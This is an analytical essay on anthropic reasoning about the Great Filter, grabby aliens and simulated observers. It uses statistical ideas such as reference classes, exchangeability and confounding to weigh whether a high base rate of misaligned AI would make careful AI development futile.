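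Under SIA, even someone who starts out confident that there is no late filter can end up thinking one is likely. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace imagines someone who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to half the filter being ahead of us, and otherwise thinks the dangers ahead stop at most nine civilisations in ten. In Hanson's illustration, one candidate in 10^22 gets through the whole filter. If half the filter is ahead, one candidate in 10^11 reaches our stage. Otherwise, at most one in 10^21 does. SIA therefore multiplies the odds by at least ten billion, which makes the one-in-a-billion possibility at least ten times as likely as the alternative.

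One might object that we know much more about ourselves than our stage of development. The LessWrong post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* originally argued that your experiences include the Earth's mass, its distance from the Sun and the history of its life, and that nobody on another planet within any reasonable distance could have those experiences. Exactly one civilisation in our region matches them whether the filter is early or late, so SIA seems to favour neither possibility.

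The author later withdrew this objection because it compared two hypotheses that already included your existence on Earth. The comparison should depend on how likely each hypothesis made it that you would exist there at all. Suppose there are four planets. If an early filter leaves life on just one of them, the chance that it is Earth is 1 in 4. If the filter is late and all four have life, Earth certainly does. Your existence on Earth therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though there is one copy of you in either case.

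### What changes under other rules

This reply resembles a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which the statistician Radford Neal proposed. Under this rule, the probability of a world is proportional to the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences. In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace applied all three rules to the filter. She found that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raise the estimated risk of human extinction, while the result under SSA varies with some of the parameters.

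Where SSA places the filter depends on the reference class. If the class includes people whose civilisations have survived the dangers ahead of us, SSA favours a large filter between us and them, because if many civilisations survived, such people would vastly outnumber people at our stage and our position would be unusual. If the class also includes creatures at earlier stages of evolution, SSA favours small filters in the past, because a large one would leave many early creatures and few at our stage. SSA gives little information about filters that act outside the class. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, SSA gives no reason to move the filter in either direction.

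SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday Argument but not this shift. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, a post that Grace expanded from her thesis, explains that the cancellation works only if the number of people in our position is the same under every hypothesis, like the ten people in the low-numbered rooms. We don't know how many alien civilisations are at our stage, and SIA favours hypotheses on which there are more of them.

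The post concludes that SIA further strengthens the shift towards a late filter, but this is true only if the late-filter universe has more observers in total. Suppose an early filter leaves one civilisation, which later grows to a million times its present size, while a late filter leaves a thousand civilisations that never grow. If the reference class includes later people, SSA favours the late filter by about a million to one, while SIA favours it by a thousand to one. SIA makes the shift smaller in this case, but it is still large.

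Grace advised raising our expectation of extinction as long as we are confident that one of the main rules is correct. How far to raise it depends on how much we trust each rule. Someone who thinks SIA has a 50 percent chance of being right, and who would otherwise make no adjustment, could average the two answers in the table and get a chance of spreading of about 2.2 percent. This is half the unadjusted estimate, whereas certainty about SIA would reduce that estimate nearly twenty-million-fold.

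### Whether the argument points at AI

A defender of the futility argument might cite the SIA doomsday argument as support. If nearly all civilisations at our stage fail, and AI is the most dangerous thing they build, misaligned AI would seem to be the normal outcome.

This doesn't follow, because SIA lowers the chance that *anything* spreads from a civilisation at our stage, including an AI that has killed its makers. Suppose SIA lowers that chance to one in a billion, and that 90 percent of misaligned AIs expand. Then at most about one in 900 million civilisations at our stage can produce misaligned AI. If misaligned AI usually expands, as is commonly assumed, SIA supports the futility argument's first premise, that many civilisations reach our stage, but counts very heavily against its second, that most of them produce misaligned AI.

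Grace also concluded from her results that, under SIA, we should worry more about causes of extinction that stop civilisations from spreading. An AI that takes over and expands isn't one of these, so she concluded that we should worry about AI less, relative to other dangers, than we otherwise would.

SIA favours outcomes that nobody could see from a distance. Some are catastrophes, such as a war or an engineered disease that leaves no survivors, or an AI that destroys its makers and never spreads. Others are harmless, since travel between stars may be impossible or civilisations may prefer to stay at home. The word "doomsday" is misleading here, because a civilisation that lives happily around one star for a billion years also counts as having failed to spread.

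One LessWrong commenter gave a worked example. Suppose that before looking at the sky, you assign 20 percent to intelligent life being common and visible, 5 percent to it being common but hard to see, 5 percent to it arising often and destroying itself, and 70 percent to it being rare. An empty sky rules out the first possibility, which leaves 6.25 percent each for hidden aliens and widespread self-destruction, and 87.5 percent for rarity. Applying the self-indication assumption (SIA) then practically eliminates rarity, and the other two end up at 50 percent each.

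The final split is even because the starting figures were equal, at 5 percent each. SIA doesn't change the relative odds of the quiet explanations if they allow equally many civilisations at our stage. Someone who first thought self-destruction ten times as likely as quiet survival would still think so afterwards. Another participant accepted that anthropic reasoning puts much of the filter ahead of us, but replied that the empty sky is still evidence against expanding AI being a major part of it. Out-of-control nanotechnology that ruined a single planet would fit better, because distant observers would hardly notice it.

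Someone who thinks careful AI development is futile can combine SIA with a high base rate of misaligned AI by supposing that misaligned AIs almost never leave home. Garrett's account also requires this if AI is to explain the silence. SIA supports the assumption by removing the main rival explanation, that hardly any civilisations exist, but it gives equal support to every other explanation in which civilisations are common but quiet.

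### Expansion speed and how full the universe is

SIA also affects questions that seem purely about engineering. Xu quotes an example from a 2021 paper by Jay Olson and Toby Ord. Someone attends two equally convincing lectures, one on the difficulties of fast space flight and one on the resources available to an advanced civilisation, and leaves undecided whether expanding civilisations travel at 0.1 or 0.9 times the speed of light. If they accept SIA and think such civilisations are possible, they should be 99.9 percent convinced of the lower speed. A civilisation that expands nine times more slowly covers 729 times less space (Olson and Ord round this to about a thousand), so it leaves room for that many more civilisations like ours.

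Kipping applied the same idea to his model of galaxies filling up. There, the filled share is f = 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k is a constant. He supposes that observers like us arise in proportion to λ, because whatever makes launches common presumably makes civilisations common too. But observers can arise only in the unfilled part. Their number is therefore proportional to

λ × (1 − f) = λ exp(−kλ).

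The number of observers peaks at an intermediate launch rate, because few civilisations arise at low rates and there is no room for them at high rates. The peak is at kλ = 1, where the filled fraction of the universe, f, is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The self-indication assumption (SIA) therefore favours a universe about this full. Kipping describes this weighting as heuristic.

The weighting also counts against the suggestion that we live in one of the last empty pockets of a nearly full universe. SIA gives nearly full universes much less weight because they contain so few observers like us. SSA gives little reason to reject the suggestion, because every observer like us would live in such a pocket, however few pockets there were.

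Kipping also argues that SIA tacitly supports the existence of expanding civilisations or machines. If nothing expanded, SIA would lead us to expect to see many civilisations, but we have detected none. Something must therefore keep the number of observers low, and expansion would do that very effectively, though he accepts that other mechanisms could too.

Kipping's peak is consistent with Grace's conclusion that almost nobody expands. Kipping ties observers to launches, which amounts to fixing the share q of civilisations that expand. Let N be the number of civilisations per galaxy that reach our stage. The number of observers is then proportional to N exp(−cNq), where c is a constant. For a given q, this peaks at N = 1/(cq), with a height proportional to 1/q. If you halve the share that expands, twice as many civilisations fit in before the universe fills up. SIA therefore favours a universe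 with many expanding civilisations that are still a small share of all those that reached our stage.

### Cook's version of the grabby aliens model

Tristan Cook made a much more detailed calculation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He put probability distributions on eight unknowns, including the number and difficulty of evolution's hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, how fast civilisations expand and what share of them expand. He then updated on when we exist, the age of our planet and the lack of visible grabby civilisations, using each anthropic rule in turn. Under SIA, the prior probability of each value of q is divided by q, the same 1/q factor as before, which Olson and Ord had also found.

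Cook illustrates this with the simulated world that had the highest likelihood in a million random draws. In that world, about 2.5 percent of civilisations at our stage become grabby, which he describes as the SIA doomsday argument in action. About 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, so about 280,000 civilisations must reach our stage there. Grabby civilisations expand at 0.8 times the speed of light and already hold around 22 percent of space. The median time until one becomes visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years.

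The 2.5 percent is the share of civilisations that become grabby in a single simulated world, not humanity's chance of survival. The other 97.5 percent include any that survive but never expand. Some of the 2.5 percent may have suffered a catastrophe, since Cook notes that a misaligned AI could destroy its makers and then become grabby itself.

Cook's prior also excludes any share below 1 percent, which matters because SIA always pushes the estimated share down. If every share between 1 and 100 percent starts out equally likely, dividing the prior by q moves the median from about 50 percent to 10 percent. If the lower limit were one in ten billion instead, the median would drop to 1 in 100,000. SIA's effect looks moderate in this model largely because of the 1 percent limit.

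The choice of rule greatly changes Cook's results. The table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe under three priors on how easily civilisations arise, with simulated observers excluded.

| Rule | Civilisations arise easily | Middle prior | Civilisations rarely arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
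| SSA, counting everyone | 68% | 89% | 95% |

A person who switches from SIA to SSA goes from near certainty that other civilisations exist to thinking that they probably don't. The choice between priors changes the estimate much less.

The result in the first SSA row also contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used SSA and concluded that grabby civilisations exist. The disagreement depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. We need grabby civilisations to explain the date at which we appeared only if these planets can. Cook's prior leaves this open, and SSA then favours the view that they can't, because it makes us more typical. Someone certain that they can should expect grabby civilisations under SSA as well.

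Cook also criticises Hanson's team for using two reference classes. They considered only planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth when estimating the number of hard steps, but all civilisations when judging how early we are. After Hanson replied, Cook maintained this criticism but conceded that there are other reasons to expect several hard steps.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment of Bostrom's, which Xu retells. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates they consider equally plausible. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely.

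Most people find this absurd, but SIA implies it. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the second by a million to one. The SIA doomsday argument involves multipliers of a similar size. Xu points out that nothing we know about the dangers ahead, or about the feasibility of travel between galaxies, seems to justify such a large shift.

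Defenders of SIA can accept the philosopher's conclusion. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* compares the idea behind SIA to fishing. You are more likely to catch a fish if the lake is full of them, and under SIA you are similarly more likely to exist if there are many observers. Defenders can also point out that SSA has its own absurd results, such as a person in room 7 becoming 99 percent confident that a fair coin landed heads.

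Another problem, described in the same source, is that SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite. Infinitely many people would then have your experiences whether the filter is early or late, and it is unclear how to compare the two infinities. Cook avoids this by counting observers within a very large but finite volume, which is reasonable but adds an assumption.

Full non-indexical conditioning has a similar problem. In a big enough universe, someone is bound to have exactly your experiences whether the filter is early or late, so the rule no longer favours either. Xu notes that the approach undermines itself, because it works only in a universe without such duplicates but overwhelmingly predicts that they exist.

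Some authors reject this way of reasoning. Lacki (2023) argues in *The Noonday argument* that we can't use observations of ourselves to constrain how common other intelligences are. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that the usual anthropic method is incoherent and has little to do with the selection effects that statisticians study. If either is right, we can base the estimate only on astronomical observations and what we know about biology and AI.

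### Simulated observers

Shulman's objection, as Xu presents it, assumes SIA for the sake of argument. The SIA doomsday argument counts only observers who evolved on planets. But a civilisation that had spread across many galaxies might be able to run detailed computer simulations of earlier civilisations, containing many people with experiences like ours. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can do this, those that can do it almost never run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. SIA strongly favours the third possibility, because it contains by far the most observers in our situation.

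The number of simulated observers could be very large. Center on Long-Term Risk cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our local supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10^29 human lives per second. If whoever controlled those resources used one part in 10^17 of them to simulate our period for one second, they would create a trillion lives, about ten times the number of people who have ever lived. Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation creates a trillion times as many simulated observers per galaxy as there would be natural ones in the doomsday scenario. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over the doomsday scenario by a trillion to one.

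In Cook's model without simulations, SIA divides the prior on q by q. If each expanding civilisation runs a fixed number of simulations of its own past, the number of simulated observers is proportional to the number of expanding civilisations, which multiplies the result by q. The two factors roughly cancel, so SIA no longer pushes q down. Xu reaches the same conclusion in words. SIA favours a universe with enough expanding civilisations to occupy nearly all the available space, but it doesn't much matter whether they are a large share of a few civilisations or a small share of many.

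Xu argues that even a small chance that people can be simulated and would be conscious is enough, because the number of observers at stake is so large. Anyone who lets SIA multiply probabilities by a trillion to support a late filter can't easily refuse to do the same for simulations. This seems right, though some people will see it as another reason to distrust SIA. Xu doesn't endorse SIA, and prefers something closer to anthropic decision theory, which is about what to choose rather than what to believe.

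A better reply, from a commenter on Cook's report, is that a simulation would probably be short, so if we are in one we are doomed anyway. If we are not in one, the original argument holds in full, because only natural observers then count and the factor of 1/q returns. This is correct, so the objection succeeds only in part. Simulated observers remove SIA's support for a late filter in the universe at large, but the support remains for someone who assumes that we are unsimulated, which is the case in which careful development on Earth could affect other galaxies.

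Cook answered that the commenter was combining two kinds of doom. Somebody might switch off the simulation we are in, or a misaligned AI might turn the real Earth into paperclips. Only the second depends on how carefully people develop AI. Such an AI would probably expand, so the evidence against expanding AI also applies to it.

The simulation objection also does not show whether the expanders are aligned with their makers. Cook suggests that they might simulate other civilisations to learn about rivals they could meet later, and a misaligned AI would have the same reason to do this.

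### Which assumptions each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Most of the filter is ahead of us | SIA; a tiny value of d × s; a prior that takes large values of d seriously; no simulated observers in the count |
| The same conclusion, from SSA | A reference class that includes people in civilisations that have survived the dangers ahead |
| Misaligned AI is the usual outcome | The assumptions of either row above; misaligned AIs that almost never expand; a prior that makes them likelier than all other quiet outcomes together |
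| The universe is about 63 percent full | SIA; Kipping's filling model; observers who arise in proportion to launches |
| Many expanding civilisations exist | SIA, with or without simulated observers; or SSA together with certainty that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life |
| We are probably alone in the observable universe | SSA; the Center on Long-Term Risk priors, including doubt about planets around long-lived stars |
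| SIA gives no reason to expect a late filter | Expanding civilisations that run many simulations of people like us; simulated people who count as observers in our situation; no assumption that we ourselves are unsimulated |

Anyone who applies these results to humanity's future must also assume that Earth has the same chance of spreading as a typical civilisation at our stage.

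## When a base rate fixes one civilisation's chances

If astronomers learned that the true base rate of misaligned AI among civilisations was 90 percent, then according to the odds version of the futility argument, Earth's chance of producing misaligned AI would also be 90 percent, whatever people did. This argument first infers one member's chance of failure from the rate in its group, and then infers from that rate what would happen if the member behaved differently. Statisticians have studied both inferences for decades, mostly in patients, and either can be wrong.

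### Which group a civilisation belongs to

Any single case belongs to many groups, and the same outcome can have a different frequency in each. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science*, quote an example from the statistician Dennis Lindley. Someone proposes using the frequency of guilty verdicts to find the chance that a defendant is guilty. Lindley asks which trials to count. They could be reruns of the same trial with a different jury, or with the same jury and different lawyers, or all Scottish trials, or only Scottish trials for the same offence. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency.

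Earth belongs to the broad group of civilisations at our stage, but also to narrower groups within it, such as those whose researchers warned about misaligned AI before anyone could build it and those in which rival states and companies are racing each other. If the base rate for the broad group is 90 percent, the rate could still be 60 percent in one narrower group and 99 percent in another. The narrowest group contains only civilisations exactly like ours at this moment, and it could have many members in a large enough universe. Lacki argues that a question about our future is a question about that group. If the future is deterministic, all its members end the same way, so their failure rate is either 0 or 100 percent, and nobody knows which.

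Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish finding one individual's probability from predicting many individuals at once. Statistical tools help with predicting many individuals but can't determine a single individual's probability. A hospital can check its forecasts for 100,000 patients against what happened to them. We can't do this for civilisations, because we have only one case and don't know its outcome.

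### When the group's frequency is the right estimate

The frequency of an outcome in a group is the right probability for a new case if you regard that case as exchangeable with a large number of old ones. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) takes this condition from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Cases are exchangeable for you, with respect to some outcome, if reordering them doesn't change the probabilities you assign. For instance, you regard two civilisations as exchangeable if you think "A fails and B escapes" is exactly as likely as "B fails and A escapes".

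Cases can be exchangeable even if they differ. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, recalls that in 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne doubted that anyone could realistically treat schools as exchangeable when the records showed that they differed widely. Such differences matter once you know which school has which features, but if you know only that some schools are better than others, you have no reason to treat any of them differently.

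Similarly, the British statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Lindley and Novick quote, held that a frequency is the right probability for an individual only if we can't pick out a subgroup with a different frequency.

The odds version is therefore right about a civilisation if all you know is that it has reached our stage. If 90 percent of such civilisations produce misaligned AI, you should give it a 90 percent chance of doing so. If you then learn that it took great care, and you think care might matter, you can no longer treat it as a random member of the group. You need the failure rate among careful civilisations, which the imaginary astronomers haven't measured.

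### How far the base rate limits careful civilisations

The base rate does put a ceiling on how well careful civilisations can do. The calculation is this report's own and involves only counting.

Let s be the share of civilisations at our stage that avoid misaligned AI, which is 1 minus the base rate. Let q be the share that develop AI carefully, and let a be the share of careful civilisations that avoid misaligned AI. Careful civilisations that avoid it then make up q × a of the total. They can't outnumber all the civilisations that avoid it, so q × a ≤ s, and therefore

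a ≤ s/q.

| Share that avoid misaligned AI (s) | Share that are careful (q) | Highest possible success rate among the careful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% (no constraint) |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

In the top row, the careful civilisations could be exactly the ones that succeeded. It's also possible that every careful civilisation failed and the successes were all careless ones that got lucky. The base rate could therefore be 90 percent whether care always works or never works.

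If 10 percent of civilisations succeed and half are careful, at least 80 percent of the careful ones must fail. Care could still be extremely valuable, because if the other 20 percent succeed, no careless civilisation does.

In the bottom row, by contrast, at least 99,999 out of every 100,000 careful civilisations fail. If Earth is exchangeable with them, careful development can raise its chance of escape by at most 1 in 100,000, so the odds version is a strong argument.

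If a fraction q of civilisations is careful, their success rate can be at most 1/q times the average. For example, if one civilisation in ten is careful, the careful ones can do at most ten times as well as average. Care could then guarantee success if the average is 10 percent, but if the average is one in a million, careful civilisations succeed at most one time in 100,000, so care makes almost no practical difference. We therefore learn little about care from a moderate base rate but a great deal from an extreme one, provided that care isn't rare. If only one civilisation in a million is careful, care could always work even with an average success rate of one in a million.

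The share of civilisations that count as careful depends on how much care we require. Perhaps half take a little more care than competition alone would produce, while far fewer might halt AI development for decades until they understood it. Suppose that one in a hundred halts and one in a thousand avoids misaligned AI. On these invented figures, the chance of avoiding misaligned AI is at most 0.2 percent for civilisations that take ordinary care and at most 10 percent for those that halt. Someone who thinks care is futile can reply that long halts are rare because hardly any civilisation in our position is capable of one, so they are no use to Earth either. That may be true, but it is a political claim that the base rate alone doesn't establish.

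The ceiling also depends on what counts as success. A civilisation that destroys itself in a nuclear war before it can build advanced AI has avoided misaligned AI, so it counts towards s. If many successes are like this, the share of civilisations that build advanced AI and keep control of it is smaller than s, and the ceiling on that better outcome is lower. Hanson's figure of 1 in 10^20, by contrast, is the chance of starting an expanding wave of colonies. Putting it into the formula gives a ceiling on how often careful civilisations spread between the stars, but a civilisation could avoid misaligned AI without spreading.

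### Watching careful civilisations fail

Now suppose the astronomers also measure a and find that careful civilisations fail more often than careless ones. This would not show that care is useless or harmful.

Doctors face the same difficulty. De Koning, Klazinga and colleagues (2005), in *The role of 'confounding by indication' in assessing the effect of quality*, compared 28 Dutch patients who had suffered a first stroke with 58 who hadn't. All of them had high blood pressure. A panel of experts checked each patient's earlier preventive care against official guidelines. The panel found shortcomings for 57 percent of the stroke patients and 69 percent of the others so that, taken at face value, worse care went with fewer strokes.

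But the stroke patients had more risk factors, 6.1 on average against 4.4, and patients with more risk factors tended to get better care, which the researchers suggest was because they saw their doctors more often. The odds ratio for a stroke with substandard care was 0.60, where 1 would mean no difference, and it rose to 0.82 when the researchers adjusted for the number of risk factors. With only 86 patients, neither figure is reliably different from 1, so the study can't show how much preventive care helps, but it does show how care that helps could appear to cause harm.

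Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment is itself linked to a bad outcome. The same confounding could easily occur among civilisations. A civilisation whose early AIs misbehave in alarming ways has good reason to be careful, and probably also faces an unusually hard problem. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 civilisations.

| | Careful | Careless |
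|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 80 of 100 avoid misaligned AI (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Hard problem | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All civilisations | 120 of 500 (24%) | 245 of 500 (49%) |

Careful civilisations succeed half as often as careless ones overall, but care raises the success rate from 60 to 80 percent where the problem is easy and from 5 to 10 percent where it is hard.

Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, explain how to separate the two influences. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y₁ if it receives the treatment and Y₀ if it doesn't, and we can observe only one of them. To find the effect on a treated group A, we would need to know how group A would have done without treatment. Since nobody can observe that, researchers substitute the results of an untreated group B. If Ȳ stands for a group's average outcome,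 the comparison they make is

Ȳ₁(A) − Ȳ₀(B) = [Ȳ₁(A) − Ȳ₀(A)] + [Ȳ₀(A) − Ȳ₀(B)].

The first bracket is the effect of the treatment and the second is confounding. In the table, the careful civilisations succeed 24 percent of the time. Without care, they would have succeeded 16 percent of the time, because most of them have hard problems. Care therefore adds 8 percentage points. The careless civilisations succeed 49 percent of the time, so confounding subtracts 33 points, and the careful civilisations look 25 points worse.

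Confounding can also make care look more effective than it is. Rich and peaceful civilisations might find it easier to be careful and also have better prospects for other reasons. They would then do better than careless civilisations even if their care achieved nothing. To limit confounding, *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (2026), a guide for junior researchers, recommends choosing comparison groups carefully and measuring how severe each patient's disease was. Both require data on individual cases, and we have none for other civilisations.

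Even complete data wouldn't be enough without some idea of what causes what. Lindley and Novick describe a trial in which 50 percent of 40 treated patients recovered, against 40 percent of 40 untreated ones. But among both men and women, the untreated did better by ten percentage points. The overall figures favoured treatment because most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often with or without it. Lindley and Novick conclude that a new patient is better off untreated.

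They then apply the same numbers to a different example, in which the treatment becomes a white variety of plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes height. White plants do better overall but worse within each height group, tall and short. Here the white variety seems the better one to plant, presumably because growing tall is part of how it produces its higher yield.

The difficulty of a civilisation's alignment problem is like the patients' sex, because it exists before anyone decides how careful to be. We should therefore compare careful and careless civilisations that have equally hard problems. The speed of AI development may be more like the plants' height. If care works by slowing development, comparing only slow developers would hide the benefit of care. Greenland and Robins warn against the same mistake in medicine, where researchers studying a change in diet have adjusted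 for blood pressure readings taken after the change, and so removed part of its effect from their results.

However, confounding is not an adequate argument for care if the base rate is extreme, because the bound applies to any group. In the invented table, careful civilisations with easy problems make up 10 percent of the total. If only one civilisation in a million avoided misaligned AI, at most one in 100,000 of even this group could have done so. An optimist would have to argue that civilisations resembling a careful Earth are extremely rare.

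### Effort that the base rate already includes

The odds version also relies on the point that the base rate already includes the results of other civilisations' precautions. This reasoning resembles an ancient argument that Cicero reports in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC). According to that argument, if you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Greeks called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all their life.

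Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he may die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must also sleep with a woman, and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In these cases, Chrysippus said, the outcome and what it requires are fated together. If you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor.

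His reply works at least as well for a base rate. In the invented table, 36.5 percent of civilisations avoid misaligned AI. The figure would have been 32.5 percent if none of them had been careful and 45 percent if all of them had. The rate already includes the effect of the civilisations' efforts.

The objection is partly right. If Earth is as careful as the average civilisation, its care is no reason to expect a better result than average. The base rate already reflects ordinary precautions, so raising the estimate because Earth takes them would count them twice. But if Earth gave up its precautions, it should expect to do worse than average, so its chance of success can equal the group's and still depend on what it does.

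Carneades, a sceptic, wasn't satisfied with Chrysippus's answer. According to Cicero, he argued that if earlier causes bring about everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. If earlier causes did bring about everything, whether you call a doctor may never have been up to you, even if the doctor is effective. Similarly, one could say that how careful Earth will be simply depends on what sort of civilisation we are.

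This is a serious problem if the outcome is fated, but much less of one if we only know how often civilisations succeed. A success rate of 10 percent doesn't determine which civilisations will be careful. If earlier causes do determine that, they include people's arguments about whether care is worthwhile. So if a civilisation became careless because it believed the idle argument, and then failed, that belief would be part of why it failed.

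### Should we assume that we are typical?

The best case for giving Earth the group's chance comes from the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place in the universe isn't special. Every civilisation at our stage can probably list features that make it look unusually wise or fortunate, and if the base rate is high, most of them still fail. Worry about AI may be one of these features. If every intelligent species worries when it starts to build machines that could replace it, and takes precautions as a result, then q is close to 1. The ceiling s/q is then barely above s, and careful civilisations can do little better than average because nearly all civilisations are careful.

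The principle is easy to misuse, though. The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses it to argue that if an AI could take over here and keep growing, this has probably happened in countless other places, and we would see the results. Since we don't, the post concludes that something probably stops the growth first. A commenter called this cherry-picking, because the empty sky counts equally against the assumption that there are other civilisations. The commenter seems right that we may assume other stars are like ours until we have enough evidence that they aren't, and that we now have that evidence.

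Lacki uses a parable to show what happens when a base rate doesn't fix one civilisation's chances. In the astrophysicist Richard Gott's 1993 version of the Doomsday Argument, we are unlikely to be living near the beginning or end of human history. The teacher in Lacki's parable argues instead that we are unlikely to be at the exact centre. Since about 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher is 95 percent confident that the number still to be born isn't between 98 and 119 billion. By this argument, there could be trillions more people or none at all. Both arguments assume that our place in history is a random draw, and they differ only in which places are considered special.

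The base rate for a civilisation depends on which others we compare it with. "We are typical" could mean typical of all civilisations at our stage, of those that saw the danger early, or of those with rival powers racing to build AI. The Copernican principle doesn't determine which, so anyone who applies it still has to solve the reference class problem.

A better approach is to start from the base rate and then adjust it for what we know about ourselves. By Bayes' theorem, for a civilisation with some feature F,

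odds of avoiding misaligned AI = s/(1 − s) × P(F | avoids it)/P(F | doesn't).

Suppose s is 10 percent, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and care is three times as common among civilisations that avoid misaligned AI as among those that don't. A careful civilisation then has odds of 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. If s is one in a million, the same evidence raises the chance only to about three in a million. To claim that Earth has a good chance despite such a low base rate, someone needs evidence that is extremely rare among civilisations that fail.

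Statisticians make a similar compromise when they estimate the results of several schools at once. As *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* explains, they move each school's estimate towards the average of all the schools, and they move it further when the estimate is more uncertain relative to how much the schools really differ. By analogy, our estimate of Earth's chances should stay close to the base rate if our evidence about Earth is weak. It can move further away if the evidence is strong or if civilisations' chances differ greatly.

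We have data on how much schools differ, but not on how much civilisations differ or how common care is among those that avoid misaligned AI. Even if we did, the factor of three in the example would measure only the correlation between care and success, and confounding could account for all of it. To estimate what additional care would do for Earth, we need models of how care lowers risk and evidence from existing AI systems.

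## How the path to advanced AI changes the effect of care

What care can achieve depends on a civilisation's development path, the sequence of technologies, developers and choices by which it reaches advanced AI. Two civilisations can both face a 95 percent chance of catastrophe and have very different reasons to be careful. One may have done too little work on a problem that more work would solve. The other may run a small risk every year for so many years that catastrophe is almost certain.

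### A single test of unknown difficulty

Suppose a civilisation gets one attempt at building advanced AI, and avoids catastrophe only if it has done enough safety work beforehand. Nobody knows how much is enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt analysed problems like this in the post *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values.

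He assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of D, a simple approach is to spread our probability evenly over the orders of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution). If D lies between x and y, the chance that an effort of z is enough is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose D lies between 1 and 10,000. Doubling the effort then adds log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success, wherever in the range a civilisation starts. A 50 percent chance rises to 57.5 percent, and a 5 percent chance rises to 12.5 percent. The civilisation with the 5 percent chance also needs about sixty times less additional effort to gain its 7.5 points, because it starts with less.

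An S-shaped (logistic) curve gives a different answer. In a simple version, each doubling of effort doubles the odds of success. This raises a 50 percent chance of success to 67 percent, a 5 percent chance to 9.5 percent, and a one-in-a-million chance to two in a million. The gain from a small extra effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it shrinks towards zero as failure becomes certain.

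The log-uniform curve suits people who can't say whether a problem needs ten units of work or a thousand, while the logistic curve suits those who have a fair idea of the difficulty and know that current efforts fall far short. Cotton-Barratt offers his log-uniform curve only as a rough approximation for the middle of the range, so it doesn't refute someone who has good evidence that we are far out in the tail. Someone without that evidence can't conclude that care is futile just because they don't know how hard the problem is.

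A high base rate of misaligned AI can make extra spending on safety more valuable. Suppose safety is equally hard everywhere, and civilisations that spend 100 units on it always fail. The difficulty must then be above 100, so Earth would gain nothing by matching them. But the remaining possibilities cover two orders of magnitude instead of four, so going from 100 to 200 units adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5.

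The problem might also have no solution. A commenter raised this possibility with Cotton-Barratt, using the example of a levitation spell from Harry Potter. The reply was that the formula assumes the task is possible, so you should multiply its result by the chance that it is. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that no amount of safety work is enough. Learning that others failed with 100 units of work raises this to 33 percent, but going from 100 to 200 units still adds 10 percentage points to our chance of success, compared with 6 before we learned of the failures. Their failures are therefore a reason to take much more care than they did, unless many civilisations have already tried that, in which case the ceiling on how often careful civilisations succeed applies.

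Cotton-Barratt describes two situations in which returns to effort look different. A task may include a large, predictable chunk of work, say 1,000 units, so that any effort below 1,000 units doesn't help. Or there may be a slow method that is sure to work at 100,000 units, so that much of the probability of success comes from reaching that level. If either is true of AI safety, modest care could achieve very little while a much larger effort achieves a lot.

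### Many developers and the race between them

A civilisation may have many developers, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. If n developers each have an independent chance c of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − c)^n.

If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 40 percent. Making one developer's work perfectly safe only lowers this to 37 percent, because the other nine are as dangerous as before. If all ten reduce their risk to 1 percent, the total risk falls below 10 percent. With 58 developers, the same reduction from 5 to 1 percent each lowers the total risk from 95 percent to 44 percent.

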